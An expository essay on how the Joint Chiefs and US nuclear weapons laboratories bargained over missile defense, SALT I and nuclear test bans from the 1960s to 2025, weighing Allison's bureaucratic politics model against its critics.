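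Governments often seek competing analysis when they suspect an agency has a stake in its own estimates. This worked in the bomber dispute because the CIA's economists had tail numbers that the Air Force could not explain away. In 1960 the Army and Navy also disputed the Air Force's estimates, but without decisive evidence they mostly gave politicians more numbers to choose from. Team B, the outside panel that CIA director George H. W. Bush approved in 1976, applied different assumptions to the CIA's own evidence. Bush did not appoint another panel to argue that Soviet aims were more modest than the CIA believed, so the competition could only raise the estimates.

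## Missile defense and the first SALT agreement

No arms agreement was at stake during the missile gap, but one was by 1972. That May, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the first results of their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. A treaty cut missile defense to almost nothing, and a five-year interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, disliked much of SALT I and could have seriously hurt its chances in the Senate. They supported it, but asked for new weapons in return.

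Political scientists have a theory about this kind of trade, and one of its standard cases is President Lyndon Johnson's 1967 decision about missile defense.

### Allison's three models

In his 1969 article "Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis", the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison explained the 1962 crisis in three ways, each based on a different model of what a government is.

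In the rational actor model, a government behaves like one person. It has aims, compares its options and picks the one that serves those aims best. To explain why Moscow put missiles in Cuba, an analyst looks for a Soviet aim that the missiles would have served.

In the organizational process model, a government is a set of large organizations that mostly do what they have practiced. Soviet crews left their missile sites in Cuba without camouflage, which made no sense in a secret operation. Allison argued that they built the sites as they did at home, where they had no need to hide them.

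In the bureaucratic politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials who want different things, and it may be something that none of them would have chosen. Allison borrowed the saying "Where you stand depends on where you sit" to describe how officials form their views. A general will tend to favor what is good for the army, and a diplomat what is good for the foreign ministry.

If the rational actor model is right, an agency's stake in a threat hardly matters, because the government will sign any agreement that serves the country. Under the bureaucratic politics model, the agency can bargain over the terms before the government signs. Under the organizational process model, the danger is that the agency will carry on as before once the agreement is signed.

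### The missile defense that nobody had asked for

On September 18, 1967, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued in a San Francisco speech that a missile defense against the Soviet Union would be futile, because the Soviets could defeat it by firing more warheads. He nevertheless announced that the United States would build a smaller defense against China, and warned his audience to resist pressure to expand it into an anti-Soviet one.

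The speech is the central puzzle of Halperin (1972), *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (antiballistic missile). Morton Halperin, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense who had taken part in the process, explained the speech by asking what each participant wanted.

The positions were already clear on December 6, 1966, when Johnson met McNamara and the Chiefs in Austin, Texas. The State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) record that the Chiefs wanted to defend 25 cities for $10 billion over ten years, and that their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, thought this might save 30 to 50 million lives in a nuclear war. McNamara replied that the Soviets would have to restore their ability to destroy American cities, and that each side would then spend $31 to $40 billion and end up no safer. His deputy, Cyrus Vance, added that the cities left out would demand protection too, so the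 real cost would be $20 billion.

Johnson asked whether there was any middle ground. He was told there was little, and asked how Congress would vote. McNamara guessed that 40 percent would side with the senators who wanted a defense, 25 percent would oppose it and the rest were open to persuasion. When Johnson asked again about a middle course, McNamara offered a limited system, although he preferred to build nothing. The system could protect American missile silos and stop an accidental launch, a small blackmail attack or a future Chinese missile.

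Others had views but little influence. According to Halperin, contractors could supply arguments and stir up Congress, but not much more. AT&T, the main contractor, wanted the work partly because its defense role helped it fend off an antitrust suit. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was set up to consider such questions, took no part in the senior discussions. In January 1967 Johnson consulted seven current and former science advisers and directors of defense research. One of them, Herbert York, later wrote that they all advised against trying to defend the population from a Soviet attack.

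*Congress and Missile Defense* (2019) recounts that Democrats in Congress warned Johnson that an "ABM gap" could become an issue in the 1968 election. The missile gap had already shown how damaging such a charge could be. Johnson also wanted to keep McNamara, avoid an open fight with the Chiefs and try for talks with Moscow. So in January 1967 he asked Congress for about $375 million to start production but put off the decision to build the system. When the Soviets rebuffed his offer of talks, he lost his excuse for waiting.

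*Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses* (Krepon, 2009) cites Halperin's explanation that McNamara opposed the system but gave way because he would not fall out with Johnson over it. An anti-Chinese system let Johnson show that he was defending the country, while McNamara could keep arguing against a defense aimed at the Soviets. The Chiefs got the first part of the larger defense they wanted. The system was nobody's first choice, but it was the smallest step that all of them would support.

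The bargaining continued after the announcement. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of Halperin's book on bureaucratic politics, notes that the Chiefs and leading senators described the system as the start of a large anti-Soviet defense. McNamara kept saying it was meant to defend against China, and the president said nothing. The first construction work looked the same as it would have for a system meant to protect cities from a large Soviet attack. The Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and residents protested. In March 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, moved most of the planned sites away from the cities, assigned them to protect missile silos and renamed the system Safeguard.

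### What the Chiefs charged for SALT I

By then the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing to negotiate. The Army stood to lose most, because it ran the missile defense program, Safeguard, which was supposed to have twelve sites. The Navy wanted a new missile submarine, the Trident, and the Air Force a new bomber, the B-1. No one proposed to ban either, but Congress was cutting military spending because of the Vietnam War, and an arms agreement would make expensive new weapons harder to justify.

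The fullest account of the Chiefs' actions is their official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (Poole, 2013). On May 1, 1972, Nixon asked Admiral Thomas Moorer, who had succeeded Wheeler as chairman, about a Soviet offer on submarine missiles. Moorer said the Chiefs would endorse it only if the Trident program was sped up immediately. On May 19 he told members of Congress that without money for the B-1 and Trident, "we could not live with this proposed agreement".

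The last round of negotiation took place on May 25, when Nixon was already in Moscow. The Soviets wanted to leave some old submarines out of the count, and Moorer advised delay. Word came back that the president was in "grievous distress". The Chiefs then offered to "acquiesce", provided that the United States accelerated its offensive weapons programs. The White House asked for more favorable wording. After considering several wordings on a conference call, the Chiefs declared themselves "in accord" but kept their condition.

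On June 2, a week after the first SALT agreement was signed, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird a list of three "assurances": better intelligence to check Soviet compliance, modernization of American forces, and vigorous research. These covered the B-1 bomber, Trident, a submarine-launched cruise missile and a missile defense for Washington. The Chiefs had attached similar safeguards to the 1963 test ban. Within days Laird asked Congress for $168 million to pay for assurances.

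| What the Chiefs wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| Trident submarines soon | Twelve planned starts in fiscal 1974–1978; the first entered service in 1981 |
| The B-1 bomber | 30 planned by mid-1979; the first entered service in 1986 |
| A submarine-launched cruise missile | The Navy began development |
| No limit on multiple warheads | No limit |
| Equal totals of missiles and bombers | A freeze that left the Soviets with more missiles |
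| Three or four missile defense sites | Two allowed; Congress paid for one, which closed in 1975 |

The Chiefs had earlier disagreed about the programs on the list. In December 1971 the heads of the Army and the Air Force both opposed a commitment to build Trident, and the head of the Navy wanted to keep the B-1 in research. Six months later all of them asked for both programs. That looks like the logrolling Snyder found in imperial Germany, though the Chiefs may also have united because the agreement worried them. The compensation went to the Navy and Air Force, which got their programs, rather than to the Army, which lost the most and ended up with a single missile defense site and then none.

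The funding the Chiefs received in return was not entirely new. They had asked for the B-1 and Trident well before the agreement, and Poole finds far more continuity than change in the plans for American forces. But in 1971 the Pentagon had intended to delay the first Trident until fiscal 1984, so the Navy probably got the submarine sooner.

### Blocking an agreement and charging for it

In the middle of a negotiation, an organization that wants to block an agreement can sound identical to one that wants something in return for its support. The second will stop objecting once it gets what it wants in return, but the first will keep finding objections because it values the agreement's failure more than anything it could be offered.

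The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted something in return for endorsing the agreement. In the WGBH interview *SALT I Negotiations*, a former member said that the Chiefs had never opposed arms reductions, only unequal or unverifiable ones. Yet they endorsed an unequal agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 launchers for land-based missiles and up to 950 submarine missiles, against 1,054 and 710 for the United States. In November 1971 the Chiefs had called a freeze on such terms militarily unsound. Six months later the Soviet lead was no smaller, but the president wanted their endorsement and they had told him their conditions for giving it.

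A more generous reading is that the Chiefs thought the agreement was sound. The officer who represented them at the talks thought a freeze was better than letting the Soviets go on building, and that American technology made up for the difference in numbers. He may well have been right, and the Chiefs could have agreed with him and still asked for something in return for their support.

William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, wanted the Senate to reject the agreements, though he did not expect it to. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Van Cleave (1972) told senators that the agreements gave away too much. But he thought the Defense Department was "absolutely correct" to insist on new weapons if the agreements went through. The same demands could therefore come from people who wanted to block the agreements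 and people who did not, and only their statements about the final vote showed the difference.

### Why multiple warheads stayed unlimited

The most important weapon that SALT I did not limit was the MIRV, a set of warheads that ride on one missile and strike separate targets. The United States was ahead in this technology. In April 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and later led the U.S. delegation, suggested pausing tests while it was still possible to keep MIRVs out of both arsenals.

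General Wheeler opposed a ban on MIRV tests. He argued that the United States needed MIRVs to get through Soviet defenses and to target some 300 new Soviet silos. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, he also called a test ban a limit on technology that was "neither desirable nor feasible". An interagency study partly supported his doubts about verification. It found that the United States could detect MIRV tests on land-based missiles from a distance, but had only an even chance of detecting them on submarine missiles. Verifying a ban on deployment would require inspectors to examine the missiles themselves.

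In 1970 the American delegation proposed to ban MIRVs, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets proposed instead to ban producing and deploying them but allow tests, with no inspections. Their version would have stopped the American program while the Soviets caught up. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, firmly expected Moscow to refuse the American offer. He recommended opening with it because a more modest proposal would then be easier to defend at home.

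So the Chiefs did not have to give anything up for this concession. They opposed a ban on MIRVs, the White House never made an offer it thought Moscow would take, and the Soviets had their own reasons to refuse. Leaving MIRVs unlimited did make the rest of the agreement easier to accept, since Moorer could tell Nixon that American warheads offset the Soviet lead in launchers. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of administration talking points, likewise argued that the agreement interrupted Soviet programs and left MIRVs and the future Trident untouched.

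The advantage was temporary. The Chiefs themselves warned in June 1972 that the Soviets, with their bigger missiles, could reverse it by adopting MIRVs. The Soviets did adopt them, and by the end of the decade American strategists feared that American missile silos were vulnerable.

### Whether the threat claims fitted the evidence

The military's numbers were better than in the missile gap, and satellite photographs had made them much harder to inflate. In December 1966 Wheeler said that the Soviets might have 800 to 1,100 long-range missiles by 1971, and by Garthoff's count they had 1,450. In July 1971 the Chiefs expected the Soviets to have up to 1,592 launchers for land-based missiles by the end of the year, close to the 1,618 in the agreement the following May.

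The weakest claim was about China, and it came from the civilians. In December 1966, McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* reported that China had fired a nuclear-armed missile 400 miles and might be preparing to test a much larger rocket. This was a reason to watch China but hardly explained the rush to build a missile defense. China did not field a missile that could reach most of the United States until the 1980s. Time's *The ABM* reported that people joked the system was a defense against Republicans, and McNamara himself admitted to "marginal grounds" for it.

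In 1972 the Chiefs exaggerated Soviet strength mainly by choosing what to count. Moorer told members of Congress that the Soviets were rapidly outstripping the United States in everything except bombers. Two weeks later the Chiefs wrote in a memorandum that the United States was ahead in warheads.

Supporters of SALT I, like its opponents, needed the Soviet threat to look large. They defended the freeze by saying that without it the Soviets would build 1,000 more land-based missiles in five years. Van Cleave, who opposed the agreement, called this "a curious reversal" of years of official predictions that Soviet construction would soon level off, and his point was fair.

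### How much the agencies mattered

Stephen Krasner attacked Allison's approach in a 1972 article, "Are Bureaucracies Important? (Or Allison Wonderland)". He argued that a president picks his senior officials, decides whom to listen to and can overrule them. Agencies get their way on matters the president is not watching, but what he watches depends on his own values. Krasner also thought the theory was bad for democracy, because it gave elected leaders someone else to blame.

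SALT I is good evidence for his view. From January 1971 Kissinger negotiated through the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) notes that he and Nixon did not tell senior security officials. The American delegation did not know about these talks for four months. In March 1972 Kissinger told Laird that perhaps Moorer should not keep his job if he could not win the Chiefs' support. The State Department historians who edited the documents on SALT judged that the Defense Department, the Chiefs, the CIA and their own department were strong players but "not the key voices".

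Robert Art argued in 1973 that senior officials' stands often don't follow from their posts. He put more weight on the beliefs they brought with them and on domestic politics. McNamara doesn't fit Allison's saying well, since he headed the department that wanted missile defense and was its chief opponent. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s*, a Stanford study, compared four explanations of the 1967 and 1969 decisions, including bureaucratic politics and the military-industrial complex. It concluded that each president chose the justification that suited his own political needs.

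In "Rethinking Allison's Models" (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued that Allison's rational actor was too simple, because a rational government also has to anticipate its rival's moves and cope with uncertainty. Simple routines can combine into complicated behavior, so an organization that follows rules need not be predictable or stupid. They thought the bureaucratic politics model included so many factors that it was hard to say what it ruled out. They also thought it neglected hierarchy, since officials who serve under a president do not bargain as equals. On this view, Johnson's odd compromise of 1967 could be the rational choice of one man with several aims and an election coming.

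Edward Rhodes tested the theory statistically in "Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?" (1994). He studied the US Navy, where the theory should do well because aviators, submariners and surface officers form strong factions. If it were right, the Navy would have spent more on carriers under an aviator and more on submarines under a submariner. Rhodes found that the branch of the officer in charge explained very little, and that ideas about what a navy is for explained more. This damages the theory, but it concerns loyalties inside one service. The quarrel over Trident and the B-1 in December 1971 was between services, and each chief defended his own service's weapon.

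Defenders of the theory mostly answered by claiming less for it. When Allison revised his book on the Cuban crisis with Philip Zelikow in 1999, they explained that "depends on" had never meant "is determined by", and they treated the rational actor model more fully. *The ABM Puzzle* says that the approach gives only part of the answer and that not every decision goes through such bargaining. Halperin's book also has a chapter on Congress. These concessions are sensible, but so many exceptions make the theory harder to disprove.

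The influence of agencies still explains some events that presidential power does not. Johnson chose a thin missile defense against China, but the early construction suited a thick defense against the Soviet Union. Nixon could deceive his own delegation, yet he spent part of a summit waiting for a more favorable response from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

### Experts and ideas

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gave a rival account based on ideas. He traced the ABM Treaty to a network of American scientists and strategists who had concluded that nobody could protect a population from nuclear attack and that trying would only speed up the arms race. Most senior officers found this theory "odd", but the government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union. One member of the network, Jerome Wiesner, came to this view while working on a study of how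 to defend the country, and he was among the scientists Johnson consulted in 1967.

Adler's account can explain why McNamara opposed his own generals with an argument about Soviet reactions, which bureaucratic politics cannot. It also explains why a treaty limiting defenses seemed sensible, when it would not have to most people in 1955. Halperin, the leading student of agency interests, was also one of the early arms control theorists who helped to create these ideas.

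But the experts lost in 1967, when their theory was already well developed. The Soviet change of mind may have had another cause. The Chiefs' delegate thought Moscow wanted a treaty to stop the American system, which was under construction by 1970.

### What decided the outcome

American officials disagreed about the treaty's purpose. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article on the treaty's origins, describes a compromise between two camps in Nixon's government. Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers thought missile defense was dangerous and wanted to stop it permanently. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought it was an American strength and wanted time to develop it.

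In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first stage of the Safeguard missile defense system, and the vice president broke the tie. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that they would never get twelve sites, so they began to favor a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level. When senators seemed willing to pay for more sites in 1970, the two men lost their enthusiasm and asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Nixon and Kissinger eventually settled for equality because Moscow would accept nothing else.

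The Defense Department did shape the details. The treaty permitted research on new kinds of defense and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were in danger. Moorer helped keep a total ban on missile defenses out of the preamble, warning that "we will lose all funding for ABM" if the ban was included.

The Chiefs could delay the treaty and demand more in return for supporting it, but its main terms depended on what Congress would fund and what Nixon and the Soviets would sign. Their endorsement was valuable because the treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, which approved it 88 to 2. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the agreements, won an amendment calling for equal numbers in any future treaty. According to an Army general's oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Jackson also got to name the Chiefs' next delegate to the talks, partly in return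 for his support. The new delegate replaced the general who had persuaded the Chiefs to stay with the American proposal a year earlier, when Moorer wanted to withdraw it.

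## American nuclear weapons laboratories and the test ban

SALT I left the armed services free to ask for new weapons. A complete ban on nuclear tests would have restricted the American weapons laboratories much more, because testing was central to their work. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California compete to design nuclear warheads, and Sandia, based mainly in New Mexico, engineers the parts around the explosive. At the height of the Cold War, the United States exploded about one warhead a week in Nevada. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes these tests as "final exams" for the scientists as well as the warheads.

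Presidents Kennedy, Carter and Clinton each tried to limit or end testing, and each had to win over the people responsible for it.

### The four safeguards of 1963

President Eisenhower wanted to stop nuclear tests, but his administration was divided over it. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the laboratories. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, he was one of the strongest supporters of testing and played down the danger of radioactive fallout.

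Kennedy's negotiators went to Moscow in July 1963 hoping for a complete test ban. The talks stalled, as earlier ones had, over how to monitor underground tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect cheating more confidently. The treaty let the laboratories go on testing underground, but Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, still urged senators to reject it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it.

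The Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the treaty would produce "euphoria" and that Americans would let down their guard. As the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* recounts, they made their support conditional on four safeguards:

1. an aggressive and continuing program of underground tests;
2. modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
3. readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly;
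4. better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

In a letter to the Senate's leaders, Kennedy gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that he would meet these conditions. The letter won over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The Joint Chiefs' fear that the treaty would cause euphoria was a guess about American politics that no evidence could have settled in advance. Their worry about cheating was reasonable, but the treaty addressed most of it by exempting underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The safeguards made the Senate vote easier to win, and they also had large effects on the arms race. In 1971 a Pentagon official credited the underground tests with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles effective. Those missiles carried multiple warheads, which SALT I did not limit.

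Some of the safeguards did not last. President Ford reduced the third, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993. By then nobody wanted to test in the atmosphere, and staying ready was expensive.

### Carter and the laboratory directors in 1978

Four days after taking office in January 1977, Jimmy Carter called for an end to all nuclear explosions. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard 2012), a student thesis based on declassified papers, reports that American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of a treaty by the end of that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a complete ban since March 1977, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980).

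This time the laboratories stood to lose testing altogether, and possibly more. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which lobbied for the ban, observed in its *Public Interest Report* of June 1978 that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore felt deeply that their laboratories had to stay open indefinitely, but the federation disagreed.

The laboratories had strong allies in Carter's government. In *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reliability Under a CTB*, a memorandum sent to the White House early in 1978, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote that there was no known way to keep the weapons highly reliable without some testing. He suggested exceptions to a ban, such as a few tests a year or very small explosions. In March Donald Kerr, who ran weapons programs at the Energy Department, told a House committee that a ban would erode confidence in the weapons and stop projects that kept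 the United States ahead of the Soviet Union.

Carter then made a series of concessions. On May 20 he replaced the permanent ban with a five-year ban. After that the United States would resume testing to ensure that its weapons were safe and reliable, unless it had found another way to do so. He refused the Chiefs' request to keep testing in the kiloton range during those five years. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a force of 12 to 15 kilotons.) Burr (2010) reports in *The Test Ban Challenge*, a collection of declassified documents, that the laboratory directors, the Chiefs and Energy Secretary James Schlesinger all complained that Carter had left them out of the decision.

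On June 15, at Schlesinger's request, Carter met Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore for almost two hours. Three weeks later the Chiefs and the Energy Department proposed a three-year ban instead. Carter had accepted it by July 11, but he again refused to allow kiloton tests.

Agnew later took credit for stopping the treaty. "There's no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around," he said in Mulkin's interview *The View from San Diego*. The dates suggest that their role was smaller. Carter had given up the permanent ban before the meeting. In July his political advisers persuaded him to get SALT II, the next agreement on long-range weapons, through the Senate first, and in September he was still inclined to sign a three-year treaty. Relations with Moscow then worsened, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any hope for the test ban. The directors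 and their allies had helped to shorten the proposed treaty, and they contributed to its failure by helping to delay it.

At a White House meeting on July 6, 1978, all the agencies said they could accept a three-year test ban. By September, Schlesinger was warning about technical risks and a confrontation with Congress, and Brown was interested in limiting the size of tests instead of banning them. The ban's opponents found another objection after each concession, which suggests that at least some of them did not want a treaty on any terms. The Joint Chiefs, by contrast, had named their conditions for SALT I in 1972 and kept to the bargain.

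Kincade noted in a contemporary article, *Banning nuclear tests*, that the main objection to a ban also changed, from whether the United States could catch Soviet cheating to whether American weapons would still work. The Soviets could ease the concern about cheating by accepting inspections and seismic stations, and they were moving toward the American position on both, but nothing they offered could ease the concern about American weapons.

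### Whether old warheads need tests

The laboratories' alarm in 1978 was therefore mainly about their own weapons. Outsiders had difficulty checking it because the evidence was secret and most of the people who understood it worked for the laboratories. Agnew thought the laboratories had credibility because everyone knew their staff had "nothing personal to gain". That may have been true of their salaries, but Agnew and Batzel ran institutions whose main business was at stake.

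Miller, Brown and Alonso set out Livermore's case for testing in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987). Tests helped keep existing weapons working, proved new designs, showed whether American equipment would survive a nuclear blast, and let scientists explore new kinds of weapon before the Soviets did. Only the first of these four purposes concerned the reliability of the existing stockpile.

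A third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, a test had revealed the problem. But Miller and his co-authors acknowledged that engineers had fixed most faults in the stockpile without nuclear tests.

Critics with long experience at the laboratories drew a different conclusion from this record. In August 1978 Bradbury, who had retired from Los Alamos, wrote to Carter with Richard Garwin, a longtime consultant there, and J. Carson Mark, the former head of its theoretical division. The Federation of American Scientists printed the letter that October in an issue of its newsletter titled *Sunset Law on Federal Employees*. The three men wrote that laboratories had kept weapons reliable almost entirely by taking them apart and inspecting them, and that it was "exceedingly rare" for anyone to explode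 a weapon from the stockpile to check that it worked. If a part decayed, they wrote, the laboratories could rebuild it to the original specifications, change its coating, or replace the nuclear explosive with an older design that had already passed its tests.

Bradbury, Garwin and Mark also explained in the letter why well-informed people disagreed. They had asked whether the laboratories could keep the stockpile from getting worse. They thought other scientists were asking whether the laboratories could keep making weapons lighter, safer and cheaper, which did require tests. They wrote that the laboratories should stop making such improvements under a ban, because an untested change could make a reliable weapon less certain to work.

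Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Carter why the laboratories had not been doing reliability tests routinely if they were so critical. He added that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode. When the federation questioned Kerr, he acknowledged that no weapon in the stockpile had deteriorated too much to work properly, although inspectors had found corrosion that could eventually cause trouble. He also said that a test might have been a requirement for his agency "but not for the country as a whole".

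Livermore's best answer to the critics was that warheads are hard to rebuild exactly, because suppliers close, materials change, and written instructions leave out things that workers know. The laboratory had recently tested two warheads, a rebuilt one for the Poseidon missile and another for a cruise missile. Both produced smaller explosions than their designers had predicted, and nobody could explain why. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whom Congress had asked for a separate opinion, thought that the stockpile was robust enough for the laboratories to rebuild warheads without testing them.

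The disagreement was therefore about how much small, unnoticed changes mattered and whether anyone would still be able to judge them. Miller and his co-authors expected weapons designers' judgment to fade in as little as three to five years without tests. They answered "a definite 'no'" when asked whether inspection and rebuilding could replace testing over the longer term.

### The Stockpile Stewardship bargain

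Congress stopped American nuclear testing in 1992, before any treaty did, by imposing a nine-month moratorium that President George H. W. Bush signed into law. The last American test took place that September. Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993 and asked for ways to keep the weapons safe and reliable without testing.

A small team from the three laboratories and the Energy Department worked out an answer. Victor Reis, the assistant secretary of energy for defense programs, chaired it. Its members from Livermore included George Miller, who had told Congress in 1987 that the country could not do without tests for long.

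Under a plan called Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship, the laboratories would study the stages of a nuclear explosion separately and combine the results in computer models. In most American weapons, conventional explosives first squeeze a piece of plutonium called a pit until it explodes, and X-rays from that explosion set off a larger one.

| What scientists need to know | How they study it without a nuclear explosion |
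|---|---|
| How the explosives squeeze the pit | A machine at Los Alamos takes X-ray images of implosions that use a substitute metal |
| How plutonium behaves in an implosion | Subcritical experiments in Nevada use too little plutonium to set off a nuclear explosion |
| What happens to matter at extreme heat and pressure | The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires powerful lasers at tiny capsules of fusion fuel |
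| How aging affects the weapons | Inspectors take warheads apart, and metallurgists study old and artificially aged plutonium |
| How the whole weapon would perform | Supercomputers simulate the explosion |

The team estimated the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing program had required. Each laboratory would get one major new project and its own supercomputer. The plan also reversed a decline in the Energy Department's budget for nuclear weapons, which had fallen to a little over $3 billion in fiscal 1995 but was back above $4 billion by fiscal 1998.

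In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, however small. He said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the nuclear deterrent without tests. He also promised to consider withdrawing from the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer vouch for a critical weapon. The directors would advise the two secretaries each year, which gave the laboratories a formal say in whether the ban continued.

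Schlesinger, by then out of office, described the limits of the directors' assurance at a 1997 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997). He said the laboratories had to say how best to manage once the country had promised to stop testing. Nobody had asked them how to make the weapons as reliable as possible, he said, and if anyone had, they would have recommended periodic tests of one or two kilotons.

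Officials from the laboratories and the Energy Department were less confident in private. Nearly all of those who met the subcommittee's staff wanted to delay joining the treaty until the program was more mature. "We hope it is good enough," one said. The staff may have picked the gloomiest remarks, since they worked for Senator Thad Cochran, who later voted against the treaty. But Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, had said openly that more testing would increase confidence.

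### A side payment or a technical necessity

Stewardship looks like a side payment because the laboratories helped design a program that would pay them, the new facilities were spread evenly among them, and the total funding was close to what they had received for testing. Reis and his co-authors write that the facilities were meant to help scientists solve the problems they expected in the existing weapons. Running them would also show that the laboratories were still competent, which would help deter other countries.

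Many experts expected helium bubbles in aging plutonium to merge into larger holes and weaken the metal. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore looked for this and did not find it. In 2006 they estimated that most plutonium pits would last at least 85 years. This result weakened the argument for quickly building new pits, which would have meant more work for the weapons complex, so it is good evidence that the laboratories were doing honest science. The scientists still lacked complete data on how old plutonium behaves in an actual implosion.

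The National Ignition Facility is harder to justify as a necessity. Its designers expected its lasers to ignite fusion, but they did not do so until December 2022. The laboratory directors kept vouching for the stockpile in the meantime, so they evidently did not need ignition. The facility's other experiments did improve the computer models.

Some stewardship program was probably necessary, because the weapons were getting older and the people who had tested them were retiring. But its size and the way it was divided are easier to explain as concessions made to win the laboratories' support. In 1978, Bradbury and his co-authors had proposed a much simpler program of inspecting weapons and rebuilding them exactly. The government never tried relying on that alone, so nobody knows how much of the stewardship budget it could have saved.

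Livermore's 1987 warning has not come true so far, since the directors have kept certifying the weapons for much longer than three to five years. The warning may still have been honest. Miller and his co-authors wrote it before the government began spending billions of dollars a year on a substitute for testing, and they had themselves asked for better computers and new experimental facilities.

### Why the Senate still said no

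By the time the Senate considered the treaty in October 1999, the laboratories had much less to lose from it. They had not tested for seven years, and Congress had created the stewardship program in 1993 without waiting for a treaty. Their funding did not depend on ratification. They could lose some freedom to resume testing later, but they had little reason to campaign for either side.

The three directors testified on October 7 that stewardship was making good progress but needed steady funding and more time before anyone could be sure of it. Paul Robinson of Sandia, the most skeptical of the three, warned that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it stopped testing completely while other countries carried out tests too small to detect. Burr describes the laboratories' support for the treaty as lukewarm at best. The Joint Chiefs said plainly that they supported the treaty with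 its safeguards.

Robinson's warning had some basis, since the treaty's monitoring network was still unfinished and very small explosions were hard to detect. The National Academy of Sciences later concluded that cheating would bring a country minor benefits at a substantial risk of discovery. The doubts about stewardship were also reasonable. In a letter to the Senate, former officials Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch argued that the program was too immature for anyone to know whether it could replace testing. Reis and his co-authors, who believe in the program, concede that such skepticism was "arguably justified" at the time.

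Senator Joseph Biden pointed out that Clinton's promises could not bind later presidents. Democrats therefore proposed an amendment to write the safeguards into the resolution of approval, where they would have had legal force. The Senate accepted the amendment but then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present".

The treaty fell 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Burr blames Republican conservatives led by Jesse Helms, who forced a vote before Clinton had made a serious case for the treaty. More favorable testimony from the laboratory directors might have won over a few senators, but probably not 19. The stewardship money had gone to the laboratories, but most of the treaty's opponents in the Senate wanted the freedom to test.

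The Senate had approved two earlier agreements that let the laboratories continue testing. It approved the 1963 treaty by 80 to 19, and in 1990 it voted 98 to 0 for a limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. The treaty it rejected in 1999 was the first that would have permanently stopped the laboratories from testing.

### The argument over new tests in 2025 and 2026

The United States had still not resumed nuclear explosive tests when President Donald Trump reopened the question in October 2025. He wrote that he had told the "Department of War", as he had renamed the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads. It already did so in many ways that involved no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant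 explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clear this up.

The Energy Department, which would have to carry out the tests, played down the instruction. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News on November 2 that the tests under discussion were "noncritical", meaning that they check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. Brandon Williams, Trump's choice to lead the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, had told senators that April that he would not advise a return to explosive testing.

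The Energy Department fought to keep testing in 1978, but by 2025 its leaders were not asking to resume. Money may be part of the reason. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested about $25 billion for the department's nuclear weapons work, up from about $19 billion the year before. Much of that was for new warheads and the factories to make them, so the total is not comparable with the original stewardship budget. But it does mean the laboratories no longer need tests to justify their funding.

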